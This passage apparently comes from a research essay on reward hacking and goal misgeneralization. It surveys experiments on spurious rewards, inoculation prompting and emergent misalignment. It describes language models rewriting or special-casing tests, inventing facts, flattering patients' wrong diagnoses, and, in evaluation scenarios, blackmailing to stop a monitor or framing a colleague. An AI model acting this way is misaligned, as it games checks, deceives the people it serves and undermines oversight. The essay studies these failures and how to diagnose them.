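Some corrections removed the model's ability to solve the problems along with the hacking. When the researchers used a probe penalty that grew with the probe's score, at twice the weight of the correctness reward, 40 percent of runs collapsed into useless answers. One answer to a programming problem just returned the number it was given. If the researchers had counted only hacks, these runs would have looked like successful corrections.

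When a failure persists after an imperfect correction, the investigators have learned little about what would happen under R\*, because they have compared two flawed rewards. Before they call the failure goal misgeneralization, they should calculate how much the failing behavior earned under the new reward. If it still earned more than the alternatives, the second run hasn't tested the intended reward.

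### One changed weight

The larger study also includes two sets of runs, each with ten seeds, that differ only in the reward. In both, Qwen3-4B wrote one-paragraph biographies of famous people and was scored on detail, correctness and quality. Detail was the number of checkable claims, up to 15. Correctness was the share of those claims that a Wikipedia article supported, and quality was a rating by another language model. The reward also included a penalty for very simple sentences. Wong and colleagues weighted the three scores equally in one set and doubled the weight on detail in the other.

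| Average score on test biographies | Before training | Equal weights | Detail doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.96 |
| Correctness | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.11 |
| Quality | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.39 |

Models trained with double weight on detail filled their biographies with invented dates, places and awards, while models trained with equal weights became more accurate than before training. Doubling the weight on detail therefore caused the inventions, at least within the 200 steps of training.

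But the equal weights don't quite express what the designers wanted. The inventive models score 1.46 under those weights, while the models trained on them score at most about 1.40, because their three scores add up to 1.40 and the remaining term can only lower the total. The supposedly correct reward therefore gives a higher score to biographies full of false claims than to those from the models trained on it. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that total scores look high after this kind of hacking, so they identify it by the combination of high detail and low correctness.

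The models trained on equal weights may have stayed honest only because training never led them to the other strategy, like the racing boat on a course without a lagoon. Even when f_B is low, investigators need to score run A's behaviour under the new reward to see whether that reward would discourage the failure if the model discovered it.

A third environment in the same study rewarded medical advice. An answer received 1.0 if it agreed with a physician's and 0.5 if it was wrong but agreed with a diagnosis the patient had suggested. The models learned to agree with patients' mistakes even though the honest answer always received a higher reward. The comparison runs also left out the patients' suggestions, so the prompts and the reward again changed together. The untrained model sometimes agreed with wrong suggestions too, so the reward can't account for all of this behaviour.

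### Traffic, lockdowns and insulin

Earlier experiments of this kind used simulated control tasks. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) designed nine flawed "proxy" rewards for four environments. In one environment, an agent controls a few cars among simulated human drivers. The true goal is short commutes, but the proxy rewards a high average speed. Large networks learned to stop a car on the slip road so that it never merged. Traffic on the highway flowed faster, but the stopped car's passengers never reached their destination.

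Five of the nine proxies led to behaviour that scored badly under the true reward. Network size also mattered, since smaller networks trained on the same proxy let the car merge. But Pan and colleagues used the true reward only to score finished agents and did not train a second set of agents on it, so their study has no run B.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, added that run for three of the same tasks and for a small grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes. The grid world's proxy also rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato appears to be watered. The table gives scores under the true reward (higher is better). Scores for the trained agents are medians over five seeds. The starting policy is a reasonable one chosen for each task, such as a model of human driving.

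| Task | Starting policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Insulin doses (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |

In all four tasks, training on the proxy made the agents worse than the starting policy, while training on the true reward made them better. The differences are far larger than the variation between seeds. The agents trained on the true reward did what the designers wanted much more successfully, but the results are average scores, so we can't tell from them whether a particular failure, such as a car blocking a slip road, still happened occasionally.

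In the tomato world, agents trained on the true reward scored 8.54. Agents trained on the flawed proxy scored higher, at 9.17, when they were penalized for straying too far from the situations and actions that were usual under the starting policy.

Researchers also disagree about which reward in the insulin task needed correcting, and so about which run would be run A. Pan and colleagues describe an agent trained to protect the patient's health, and they judge it by the cost of treatment, from the point of view of a patient who can't afford the safest plan. Laidlaw and colleagues treat health as the true reward and the cost-cutting reward as the flawed proxy.

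### Who knew the correct reward?

These pairs indicate that the reward was the main cause of the rewritten tests, the invented biographical details and the poor results in the control tasks. No failure clearly persisted under a fully corrected reward. But this is weak evidence about how common failures that do persist are, because the researchers set out to study flawed rewards. They built most of the flaws themselves or chose tasks where others had built them, so they knew what to correct and could usually compute the corrected reward for every step of training.

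Laidlaw and colleagues also studied a chatbot, a task for which nobody had such a reward. Following Gao and colleagues (2022), they treated a large reward model as the "true" reward and a smaller one as the proxy. Unrestrained training on the proxy lowered the true score from 16.37 to 9.16. Although the large model was good enough to expose the proxy's failure, they did not report a run trained on it, because they found that a chatbot could exploit the large model too if trained on it hard enough.

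Developers of coding models have a similar problem. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 873 recorded solutions from the training data for the coding model SWE-agent-LM-32B. In 19.4 percent of them, the code passed its tests but behaved differently from the reference solution in a case that the task description covered. The paper also repairs weak tests by generating new ones. The reference solution must pass the new tests, and a language model must then approve them. Retraining with the repaired tests would show how much of a failure the known gaps had caused. If some of the failure remained, the developers would still have to find out whether the new tests had gaps too.

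## If behaviour survives a change of reward, has a wrong goal been learned?

A behaviour can survive a change of reward even if no wrong goal has been learned. Researchers have replaced correct rewards with zeros, random numbers or the negated reward, and the trained systems still did the original task well. The behaviour survived because of the data, the starting model or the training method. An unwanted behaviour could survive retraining under R\* for the same reasons.

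### A robot that hops under the opposite reward

The clearest example comes from Li and colleagues, who trained agents offline on fixed logs relabelled with wrong rewards. Some of the logs were recordings of the hopper, a simulated robot that should move forward as fast as possible without falling over. On several datasets, the agents trained on wrong rewards earned much more of the true reward than the policy that had made the recordings, and in a few cases more than agents trained on the true reward.

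This becomes a retraining test if we suppose that the designers intended the negated reward and used the original by mistake, so that hopping forward is the failure. The agents in runs A and B both hop, so the failure persists under the "correct" reward. Investigators would usually interpret that as goal misgeneralization.

The actual explanation has two parts. First, offline methods are pessimistic, which gives the agent an incentive to stay in situations the data covers. Li and colleagues call this a "survival instinct". Second, a hopper recording stops when the robot falls, so the long recordings are mostly the ones in which it hops well.

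For example, suppose an episode can last 1,000 steps and the method counts every step without data as −1. One recording ends in a fall after 200 steps, and another continues to the end. The true reward averages 0.5 per step in both recordings.

| Reward in the log | Falls after 200 steps | Hops for 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| True | −700 | 500 |
| Zero | −800 | 0 |
| Random, averaging 0.5 | −700 | 500 |
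| Negated | −900 | −500 |

Staying upright always scores higher than falling early, as long as the penalty for each missing step is large enough. At −0.3 per missing step, falling early would score −340 under the negated reward and hopping would score −500, so the agent should prefer to fall.

Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents with five offline methods, and the exceptions support their explanation. In the half-cheetah task, every recording lasts 1,000 steps, so a recording's length doesn't indicate its quality. Agents trained on wrong rewards in this task mostly did no better than the recorded behaviour or a direct imitation of it. On hopper logs that mixed many different policies, wrong rewards also led to worse performance than the true reward, because the agents had many ways to stay within the data. The wrong-reward runs on the hopper changed more than the reward, though,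 because the researchers also removed the final transitions of episodes that had ended early.

They warn that the bias in a log can also prevent an agent from learning the right behaviour, even when it is trained on the right reward. They recommend training on wrong rewards as a routine control, to find out how much of an agent's performance comes from the reward.

### Better at maths after a coin toss

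Li and colleagues wrote that online reinforcement learning lacks this robustness, but later work found a similar effect in language models that generate their own training data. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialized in mathematics, with several different rewards. Before training, the model solved 49.4 percent of the problems in MATH-500, a standard test.

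| Reward | What earned a 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | The correct answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The model's own most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | A particular wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer inside a box | 13.8 |

The gains depended heavily on the model. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B also improved with every reward, although random rewards helped only after more than 100 steps. Two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with every reward except the random one. OLMo2 models made significant gains only with ground-truth rewards, and Llama models generally gained little or got worse with spurious rewards.

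Shao and colleagues suggest that the "incorrect" reward still reinforced mostly sound reasoning, because many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones. The reward also required an answer that a program could extract. The researchers used only questions where the model's majority answer was wrong, so the training problems changed along with the reward. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) uses a stricter "inverted" reward, which gives 1 to every wrong answer and 0 to every correct one.

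The effect of random rewards is harder to explain, because on average they don't push the probability of any answer up or down. GRPO compares answers within a group, so when most of the model's answers are correct, most of the rewarded answers are correct, but so are most of the penalized ones.

### Disputed explanations

Shao and colleagues think that training amplified Qwen2.5-Math-7B's existing tendency to write Python code. Before training, the model wrote code in 65 percent of its answers, although it could not run the code. Those answers were correct 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 28.0 percent for the rest. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6 percent.

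If accuracy had stayed the same for each kind of answer, this shift would have raised the total score to about 59.5 percent, accounting for roughly half of the gain. Other changes must have contributed, and Shao and colleagues mention less repetition. When they rewarded only answers without Python, the format reward stopped helping, but the incorrect reward helped as much as before on MATH-500.

The same tendency to write code lowers other models' performance. OLMo2-7B-SFT wrote code in 98 percent of its answers and did worse with code than without it, so making it write code even more often would not help.

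Shao and colleagues suggest that random rewards can amplify a behaviour because of *clipping*, which limits how far one update can move the probability of each token (a word or part of a word). With a limit of 20 percent, a token with probability 0.50 can rise to 0.60, but one with probability 0.01 can only rise to 0.012. They argue that this favours what the model already tends to write. When they removed the effect of clipping in three ways, random rewards no longer gave a robust improvement. But these runs were unstable, and performance still improved with some random seeds.

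Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this account. They derive limits on the size of the clipping bias and conclude that it can't provide a useful learning signal. In their analysis, clipping makes the model more deterministic, which doesn't by itself make it more accurate. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, which they attribute to the model's initial accuracy, since a more accurate model produces fewer wrong answers that random rewards could reinforce.

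Another explanation for the gains, given in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, is that the model had already been trained on test data. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for the mechanism. They found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete truncated test questions from memory, while Llama and OLMo showed no such effect. During training on incorrect rewards, Qwen came to assign higher probability to the MATH-500 answers but lower probability to the full text of questions and answers. Llama and OLMo came to assign lower probability to both.

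Yan and colleagues also copied internal activity from the trained Qwen model into the original, one layer at a time. This recovered much of the accuracy gain, while the same procedure recovered very little in Llama, which suggests that training had made stored answers easier for Qwen to retrieve. On LiveMathBench, a test they consider free of leaks, accuracy rose only slightly. It rose on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, so they suspect this gain came from better formatting or latent ability rather than memory.

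The results on two other tests fit the contamination account. Shao and colleagues found that random rewards raised accuracy by 10.2 points on the 2024 questions from AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On the 2025 questions, written after the models' training data ended, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

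Some researchers doubt that much of the reported improvement is real. According to Chen and colleagues, Oertell and colleagues (2025) found that random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse, and attributed the reported gains to the training algorithm's heuristics and to flaws in the evaluation. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven popular papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most had reported starting scores well below those from official or standardized evaluations. In quite a few cases, the trained model did worse than a properly evaluated starting model. Part of the apparent learning may therefore be adaptation to the format of the test. In a February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues warn that gains from random rewards may not reflect genuine improvements in capability.

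### Two models, the same answers and the same coin tosses

*Probe with Participation Trophies* provides the best evidence that the starting model matters. Mao and colleagues trained two OLMo-2 checkpoints on identical answers and random rewards. One checkpoint came from the end of pretraining, and the other had been trained on a further 5 billion tokens of more carefully selected text.

| Source of the answers | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before | Best of 16 runs | Mean gain (points) |
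|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 9.5% | 0.6 |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 80.0% | 4.5 |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 14.0% | 2.9 |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 57.0% | 13.7 |

The later checkpoint gained more on average from both sets of answers. The answers and rewards were the same for both checkpoints, so they can't account for the difference. Chen and colleagues' explanation can't account for it either, because the same number of wrong answers were rewarded by chance in both cases.

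The 80 percent result needs caution because one of its 16 runs gained 66.5 points, which is nearly all of the total gain. The other 15 gained only about 0.4 points on average. The comparison using the later checkpoint's answers is more convincing because its mean gain doesn't depend on a single run.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the maths questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, training with random rewards raised a checkpoint's score on real problems from 20.5 percent to as much as 68.5 percent. Without the instruction, the score never rose above 23 percent. The wording of the prompts can therefore affect what a model learns from a reward that contains no information.

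Mao and colleagues also saw gains on newly generated arithmetic problems, so memorized test questions can't explain all of the gains, though they may explain much of Qwen's gain on MATH-500. I think the causes can differ between models and tests.

### What persistence does and doesn't establish

If a failure occurs under R and again under R\*, with everything else fixed, then the differences between the two rewards weren't necessary for it. The retraining test alone doesn't support a stronger conclusion.

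Behaviour that survives a change of reward may still have been caused by the reward. R and R\* usually have a lot in common, and the shared part may cause the failure. For instance, both may reward an answer that a program can read. The two rewards might also cause the same failure in different ways.

If the reward isn't responsible, the behaviour could still come from several other sources. The data may leave little room for any other behaviour, as with the hopper. The starting model may already have the behaviour, as Qwen did with Python. The training algorithm may strengthen whatever behaviour is common, as Shao and colleagues suspect clipping does.

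The data, the starting model and the algorithm are possible explanations of where a behaviour came from, whereas a learned goal describes what the system now does or why it does it. Any of the three could have helped to produce a goal, or just a habit that fails in some situations, and we can't tell which from the behaviour's persistence.

The hopper and Qwen experiments make this easier to see because the surviving behaviour was good. Nobody would infer from Qwen's higher scores that it had acquired a secret goal of solving maths problems, and the inference is no stronger when the surviving behaviour is bad.

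### Control runs

Investigators can narrow down the source of a persistent failure with a few more comparisons:

- Test the starting model without any training, using several reasonable prompts. Shao and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 15.0 points just by making its answers begin with "Let's solve this using Python."
- Train with random rewards. If the failure still appears, the system didn't need any information from the reward to learn it.
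- Repeat the R and R\* runs with another base model. If the failure disappears, the original starting model probably contributed, provided that the new one is capable enough to show the failure.
- Change the training data, and test on material that the model can't have memorized. The environment-only test is one version of this.
- Change the suspected part of the algorithm, such as clipping.

The control without training takes little compute but is easy to do badly. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up to Shao and colleagues' paper, reports that a meaningless prompt improved the same model's MATH-500 result by 19.4 percent over the default prompt. If that means percentage points, as it does in Shao and colleagues' paper, the prompt improved the result almost as much as training with random rewards did. An investigator who tried only the default prompt would have attributed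 this ability to training.

Feedback can also help without changing the model's weights. In *TR-ICRL*, Jiang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) put messages about earlier answers into the prompt of Qwen2.5-7B. False messages still improved its results, though less than messages based on a majority vote. They suggest this is partly because the model is usually wrong on hard questions, so a message calling its answer wrong is often true. Before using a "wrong" reward as a control, investigators should therefore check how often it is right.

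A constant reward of zero can't replace the random-reward control under GRPO, because answers with equal rewards produce no update. Results with random rewards also vary so much between seeds that a single run could easily mislead.

Suppose a system fails in 90 percent of test situations after training with R and in 88 percent after training with R\*. These invented results show how two of the controls could change the diagnosis:

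| Failure rate without training | Failure rate with random rewards | Most likely source |
|---|---|---|
| 87% | 88% | The starting model already had the failure |
| 5% | 85% | The data or the algorithm produced it without help from the reward |
| 5% | 6% | Something that both R and R\* reward |

The coin agent should fit the last row. An untrained network doesn't run skilfully through platform levels, and random rewards would be unlikely to teach it to. The agent needed information from the coin reward, but that information fitted both "go right" and "get the coin". People usually mean this process when they talk about goal misgeneralization. The retraining test alone gives the same result for all three rows.

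### Does requiring competence rescue the test?

A defender of the test can reply that persistence was never supposed to be enough to show goal misgeneralization, which also requires the system to pursue an unintended goal competently, in a new situation, after behaving well in training. These conditions do exclude many false positives. For example, a model that retrieves memorized answers and then fails on new questions isn't competently pursuing another goal, because its capabilities have failed to generalize.

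They also exclude the hopper with the swapped labels. Its agent moves competently, so a test of competence alone would not reveal the mistake, but it scores badly in training under the reward that is supposed to be correct. The coin agent, by contrast, collected its reward reliably until the researchers moved the coin. Investigators should therefore report how well run B's system scores under R\* in the training situations as well as how often it fails at test. If it does badly in both, it never learned the intended task and so had no good behaviour to misgeneralize.

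However, the reply doesn't justify the inference about causes. Suppose a model picks up a strong habit in pretraining, and the habit happens to earn full reward under R\* in every training situation. At test, the habit leads the model to do something skilful and unwanted. This case meets all the conditions, but the model had the habit before either run began. Developers who respond by adding variety to the reinforcement learning stage may succeed, but they might do better to start from a different model. They can only find out which is more promising from the controls.

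Whether such a habit counts as a goal depends on what counts as pursuing one, and retraining does little to settle that. When a failure passes all of these checks, most of the evidence for a wrong goal comes from the system's competence at test, its good scores in training and the results of the control runs. A high f_B shows only that correcting the reward wasn't enough to prevent the failure.

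## Can the same reward produce different dispositions?

Two systems trained with the same reward can end up with different *dispositions*, or tendencies to behave in certain ways across situations, including ones that did not come up in training. In several experiments on language models, researchers kept the scoring the same and changed only the *framing*, the text in the training prompts that describes the kind of behaviour the task calls for. This changed how often the trained models cheated and, in some cases, how they behaved on unrelated tasks.

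Many of these experiments use *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. No program scores the model's own attempts, so the choice of examples takes the place of the reward.

### Honest answers that made a model cheat more

In a 2025 experiment, researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems with test cases. In each problem, one test case was wrong. For example, one problem was to find the smallest of three numbers, but one test case gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. Code could pass every test only by *special-casing*, which means recognizing a particular input and returning the answer given in the test. The researchers counted special-cased code as a hack.

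1. GPT-4o-mini answered the problems under a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message) telling it to pass the tests even if it had to special-case. Under this prompt, 28 percent of its answers were hacks.
2. The researchers drew ten answers to each problem, selected honest ones and deleted any hacks that remained. This left 146 examples.
3. They trained GPT-4o-mini on these examples, but removed the system prompt that had encouraged hacking.

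The trained model hacked significantly more often on new problems of the same kind than it had before training. The researchers also trained a model with the system prompt left in place, and repeated both versions using only examples that were hacks. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) cites the experiment as a case in which removing explanatory context increased reward hacking.

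| Training prompt | Honest examples only | Hacks only |
|---|---|---|
| Encouragement kept | Less hacking than before training | More hacking than before training |
| Encouragement removed | More hacking than before training | Most hacking of all |

If the hacks represent a flawed reward and the honest examples a corrected one, the two rows support different diagnoses. When the encouragement stays, correcting the examples brings hacking below its starting level, so the bad examples look like the cause. When the encouragement is removed, the same correction reduces hacking but leaves it above the starting level, so part of the failure persists.

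Neither specification gaming nor goal misgeneralization fits this result well. Every example was good, which rules out specification gaming under the feedback criterion. Goal misgeneralization by definition appears in new situations, but the test problems came from the same distribution as the training problems.

The researchers think the cause is the reasoning the model wrote before each answer. In half of the training traces, the model mentioned the tests. In 32 percent it said it intended to pass them, and in 20 percent it identified a test as incorrect. In one trace, the model planned to return the wrong number to satisfy a faulty test, but then wrote code that correctly returned the largest of three numbers. With the encouraging prompt removed, training on such examples teaches the model to think about passing tests when nobody has asked it to.

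Another possible cause is *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from text written by a copy of itself, even if the text shows no sign of the trait. To check this, the researchers trained other models on GPT-4o-mini's answers. GPT-4o hacked more afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already had high hacking rates, hacked less. But in every model, removing the encouragement led to more hacking than keeping it, so the effect isn't purely subliminal.

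One objection was that the language model judge might have missed some hacks. The researchers found two or three such cases by hand and removed them. They had also seen the effect in a multiple-choice version, which needed no judge. A harder objection is that they never trained a model on the code without the reasoning. Several commenters expected the effect to mostly vanish in that case, and the researchers agreed that the control would be valuable. Without it, their explanation is plausible but unproven.

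Selecting honest examples is also a weaker correction than rewarding honesty because, like the screening in the LeetCode study, it never penalizes a hack. An R\* that penalized hacks might have prevented the increase. The researchers think this mechanism almost certainly doesn't explain why leading models hack today.

### Asking for the behaviour that nobody wants

*Inoculation prompting* changes the framing in the opposite direction. Two October 2025 papers with the main title *Inoculation Prompting* introduced it, one by Tan and colleagues and the other by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues.

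1. The developers start with training examples that teach something useful along with an unwanted behaviour.
2. They add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behaviour, and leave the answers as they are.
3. They fine-tune the model on the result.
4. They remove the instruction when they test or use the model.

Wichers and colleagues tried this in four settings, mostly with at least five seeds each.

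| Model | Unwanted pattern in the examples | Content of an added instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2-7B | Code that returns only the output the visible test expects | Write code that fails on all other inputs |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Restaurant reviews that mention ambiance always have high scores | Reviews in the ambiance category are more positive |
| Gemma 2B Instruct | Praise for the user's maths answer, which is always right in training | Behave as if the user's solution is correct |
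| Qwen-2-7B | Persuasive but toxic replies to Reddit posts | Write a very mean and disrespectful reply |

Every training example in the coding setting was a hack, but with two of the four inoculation prompts, the trained model solved more problems correctly than before training. Wichers and colleagues suggest that the model could still learn from the hacks how to follow instructions and write valid code. In the restaurant setting, the test reviews reversed the training pattern, and the best prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost to the misleading examples. Four of five prompts reduced toxicity compared with a baseline that only asked for good behaviour at test time.

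The method is sensitive to wording. In the maths setting, the prompt "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced the model's tendency to agree with wrong answers, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective.

A simple model of the method explains why an instruction should elicit the unwanted behaviour strongly. Suppose the behaviour has a measurable level T. Then

T_after = T_before + k(T_data − T_prompt).

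T_before and T_after are the levels of the behaviour without the instruction, before and after training. T_data is the level that training pushes the model towards, T_prompt is the model's level with the instruction before training, and k measures how well the change carries over when the instruction is removed.

Suppose T_before is 5, T_data is 90 and k is 1. An instruction that raises the behaviour to 80 leaves a gap of 10, so T_after is 15. An instruction that raises it to 20 leaves a gap of 70, so T_after is 75. An irrelevant instruction that leaves it at 5 gives no protection, so T_after is 90. In a small test with GPT-4.1 mini, Wichers and colleagues found values of k close to 1.

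If this is right, developers should be able to choose a prompt by testing candidates on the untrained model. The correlation between how strongly a prompt elicited the behaviour and how well it worked was 0.90 in the restaurant setting, 0.69 for toxicity, and 0.57 both in the maths setting and in a coding test with another model, Mixtral. The method failed for Qwen-2-7B because none of the prompts made the untrained model hack.

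The formula also fits the experiment with honest examples if T measures reasoning about tests rather than hacking. When the encouraging prompt was present, the model already reasoned about tests as much as its examples did, so it had little left to learn. Without the prompt, it reasoned about tests less than the examples did, and training closed that gap.

### Spanish, capitals and evil assistants

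To illustrate the method, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters, and the model picked up both habits. When the training prompts also said "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered other questions in English but still often used capitals. An instruction about capitals had the reverse effect. The examples were the same in all cases, so the added sentence determined which habit carried over to other questions.

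They also studied *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in many other ways. For instance, a model trained to write insecure code without warning the user may later express hostility towards humans. Telling the model during training that it was a "malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced this broader misbehaviour for three datasets, but the models still learned the narrow behaviour.

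Tan and colleagues think the instruction makes the examples less surprising. If the prompt already accounts for insecure code, training should change the model's general character less. To test the idea, they taught a small Qwen model that "Bob" speaks Spanish and "Alice" writes in capitals. Telling the model that it was Bob then worked about as well as an explicit instruction about Spanish. Telling it that it was Alice had a much weaker effect, so the evidence only partly supports the idea.

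### The same loopholes with and without permission

Both of these papers studied only supervised fine-tuning. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) used reinforcement learning, training Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with GRPO on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests. The system prompt included hints about hacks, such as ending the program before any test could run. In some runs, it also permitted hacking, for example with the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case." As a control, Jose and Stastny trained models on a version of the tasks with the loopholes patched.

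They then measured misalignment on tasks unrelated to the training. In one scenario, the model could use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system, and in another, it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. They combined ten such measures into an overall score from 0 to 1.

Models that learned to hack without permission became more misaligned, with scores between 0.25 and 0.36 across five runs. Models that hacked with permission scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack. Training on the patched tasks also prevented the increase in misalignment.

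The result of a retraining test that counts broad misalignment as the failure would therefore depend on the prompt. If the prompt doesn't permit hacking, patching the loopholes removes the misalignment, which suggests that the reward caused it. If the prompt does permit hacking, the model gets the same reward for the same hacks but develops little misalignment, so a corrected reward has almost nothing to remove. If the test instead counts hacking during training as the failure, permission doesn't help, because models given permission also hack.

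The prompt also affects the training data, since the model is more likely to try hacks that the prompt permits. Jose and Stastny note that inoculation can speed up hacking. Changing only the prompt between two runs therefore changes their training data too, which is the same complication that arises when changing only the reward.

Other results from reinforcement learning are mixed. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 percent in a production training setup at the AI company Anthropic. But Jose and Stastny report that Golechha and colleagues (2026), at the UK AI Security Institute, saw no measurable benefit in the models they tested. Jose and Stastny used some of the same misalignment tests, so the tests alone are unlikely to explain the difference.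 It may depend on the models and training tasks.

### Changing what the model believes about hacking

Jose and Stastny also tried to give the model permission to reward hack before reinforcement learning began. They trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix flaws. Afterwards, the model described hacking favourably, defended this view in debate and judged its own hacks more leniently.

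The documents did not prevent misalignment. When these models learned to hack, their scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, higher than in any run with neither the documents nor the permission. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance (permutation test, p = 0.008). Part of the increase came before reinforcement learning, because the documents had made the model worse on the blackmail scenario. The rest of the pattern remained when the researchers excluded that scenario. Inoculation prompting still worked on these models, although one version was unreliable.

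A different set of documents had the intended effect. It described reward hackers as people who prefer to judge actions by their consequences, a link the original model showed little sign of making. After learning to hack, a model trained on these documents judged actions this way much more often. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents at this scale can create a new association but do not easily override an old one, such as that between cheating and bad character. They tested only one model and one set of tasks, and larger or more specific collections of documents might work better.

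Investigators running the retraining test therefore can't verify a framing by asking the model about it. Two models can both answer that hacking is acceptable and still learn very different things from the same reward.

### A few bad examples before training

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) changed the starting model more directly. The task is an arithmetic game in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model writes its expression in one file and can also edit a second file, which contains the test. R gives 1 if the test passes, whereas R\* gives 1 only if the expression reaches the original target and uses each number once. The researchers trained every model with R and a small reward for formatting, and used R\* only to measure cheating.

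Only two of the eight models that began reinforcement learning directly learned to hack. The others got better at the game despite the flawed reward. The researchers then took the models that had not hacked and, before reinforcement learning, fine-tuned them on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. The researchers had kept every solution that passed the test, so about 1.2 percent of them, fewer than 200, were hacks.

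All the models still had hacking rates near zero after fine-tuning, but several began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct eventually hacked in 96.3 percent of its answers when it always chose its most likely output. Llama3.1-8B stayed near zero.

This comparison alone can't show that the hacks were responsible, because the fine-tuning data also contained thousands of correct solutions. A second experiment kept the number of examples at 2,000 and varied only the share of hacks.

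| Model | Hacking rate with 5% hacks in the examples | With 10% or 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | About 19% | About 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | About 40% | About 45–52% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | About 80% | About 80%, reached sooner |

More hacks in the examples made the models start hacking earlier and also raised the final hacking rate in the two Qwen models, even though the reward was the same throughout. A developer who trained only Llama3.1-8B might never have noticed that R was flawed, while one who used the fine-tuned Qwen model would have found a very high f_A.

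The bad examples may also affect how a model cheats. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the test, whereas Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone, changed the target number to one it could reach. The models also differ in size, so the examples may not fully explain the difference.

### Misbehaviour that returns with the prompt

A model can also behave well without the inoculation prompt because it has learned to misbehave only when the prompt is present. Dubiński and colleagues attribute this argument to Riché and Warncke (2026), who say in the title of their post that such "conditionalization" confounds inoculation results. On this view, test results after inoculation look good partly because the tests omit the prompt.

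Developers want some of a model's behaviour to depend on the prompt. If a model hacks when someone asks for a hack and writes honest code otherwise, it is following instructions. It is a problem when other prompts trigger the same behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code while telling it that it was a malicious, evil assistant. The model later gave misaligned answers under harmless system prompts, including one that described it as "a maximally truth-seeking AI". The same prompts did not have this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

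In another experiment, the researchers trained models on 90 answers that matched facts about Adolf Hitler's life, mixed with about 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the models gave Hitler's name as their own in 31 percent of answers when questions used the same format as those 90. The inoculation prompt was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character." Seven of ten inoculated models used the name in at most 1 percent of answers without the prompt. When the researchers put the prompt back, the rate rose to nearly 100 percent. Even when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters," the models gave the name at substantial rates.

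Another inoculation prompt had narrower effects. It was about giving answers a well-known 20th-century person might have given, and the behaviour returned only under prompts with very similar wording. Dubiński and colleagues therefore treat the two cases as examples of what can happen, not as a general pattern.

The problem was smaller when training looked more like reinforcement learning. GPT-4.1 learned to give wrong answers to trivia questions, either from its own answers or from another model's. Under the exact inoculation prompt, 11.6 percent of its answers to other questions were misaligned after training on its own answers, and 21.6 percent after training on the other model's. Including reasoning also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, whose misalignment under the inoculation prompt was 18.4 percent in a run without reasoning and 3.1 percent in a run with full reasoning traces. None of these runs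 used reinforcement learning, so it remains uncertain how large the problem would be with it.

Conditioning on the prompt probably can't explain all of inoculation's success. If models only noticed that the test prompt differed from the training prompt, any added sentence should work. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions unrelated to hacking, such as one forbidding the language C#, did much worse than instructions asking for hacks. Tan and colleagues found that a placebo closely resembling a working prompt, but without the sentence about errors in the code, didn't reduce emergent misalignment. The prompt's meaning therefore matters, even though the behaviour can reappear in unexpected contexts.

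Given these results, investigators should measure f_A and f_B with the training prompt, some close variants of it and some ordinary prompts, and report the failure rates separately. If they test both systems only with a neutral prompt, they may record a low failure rate for a system that fails often under slightly different instructions.

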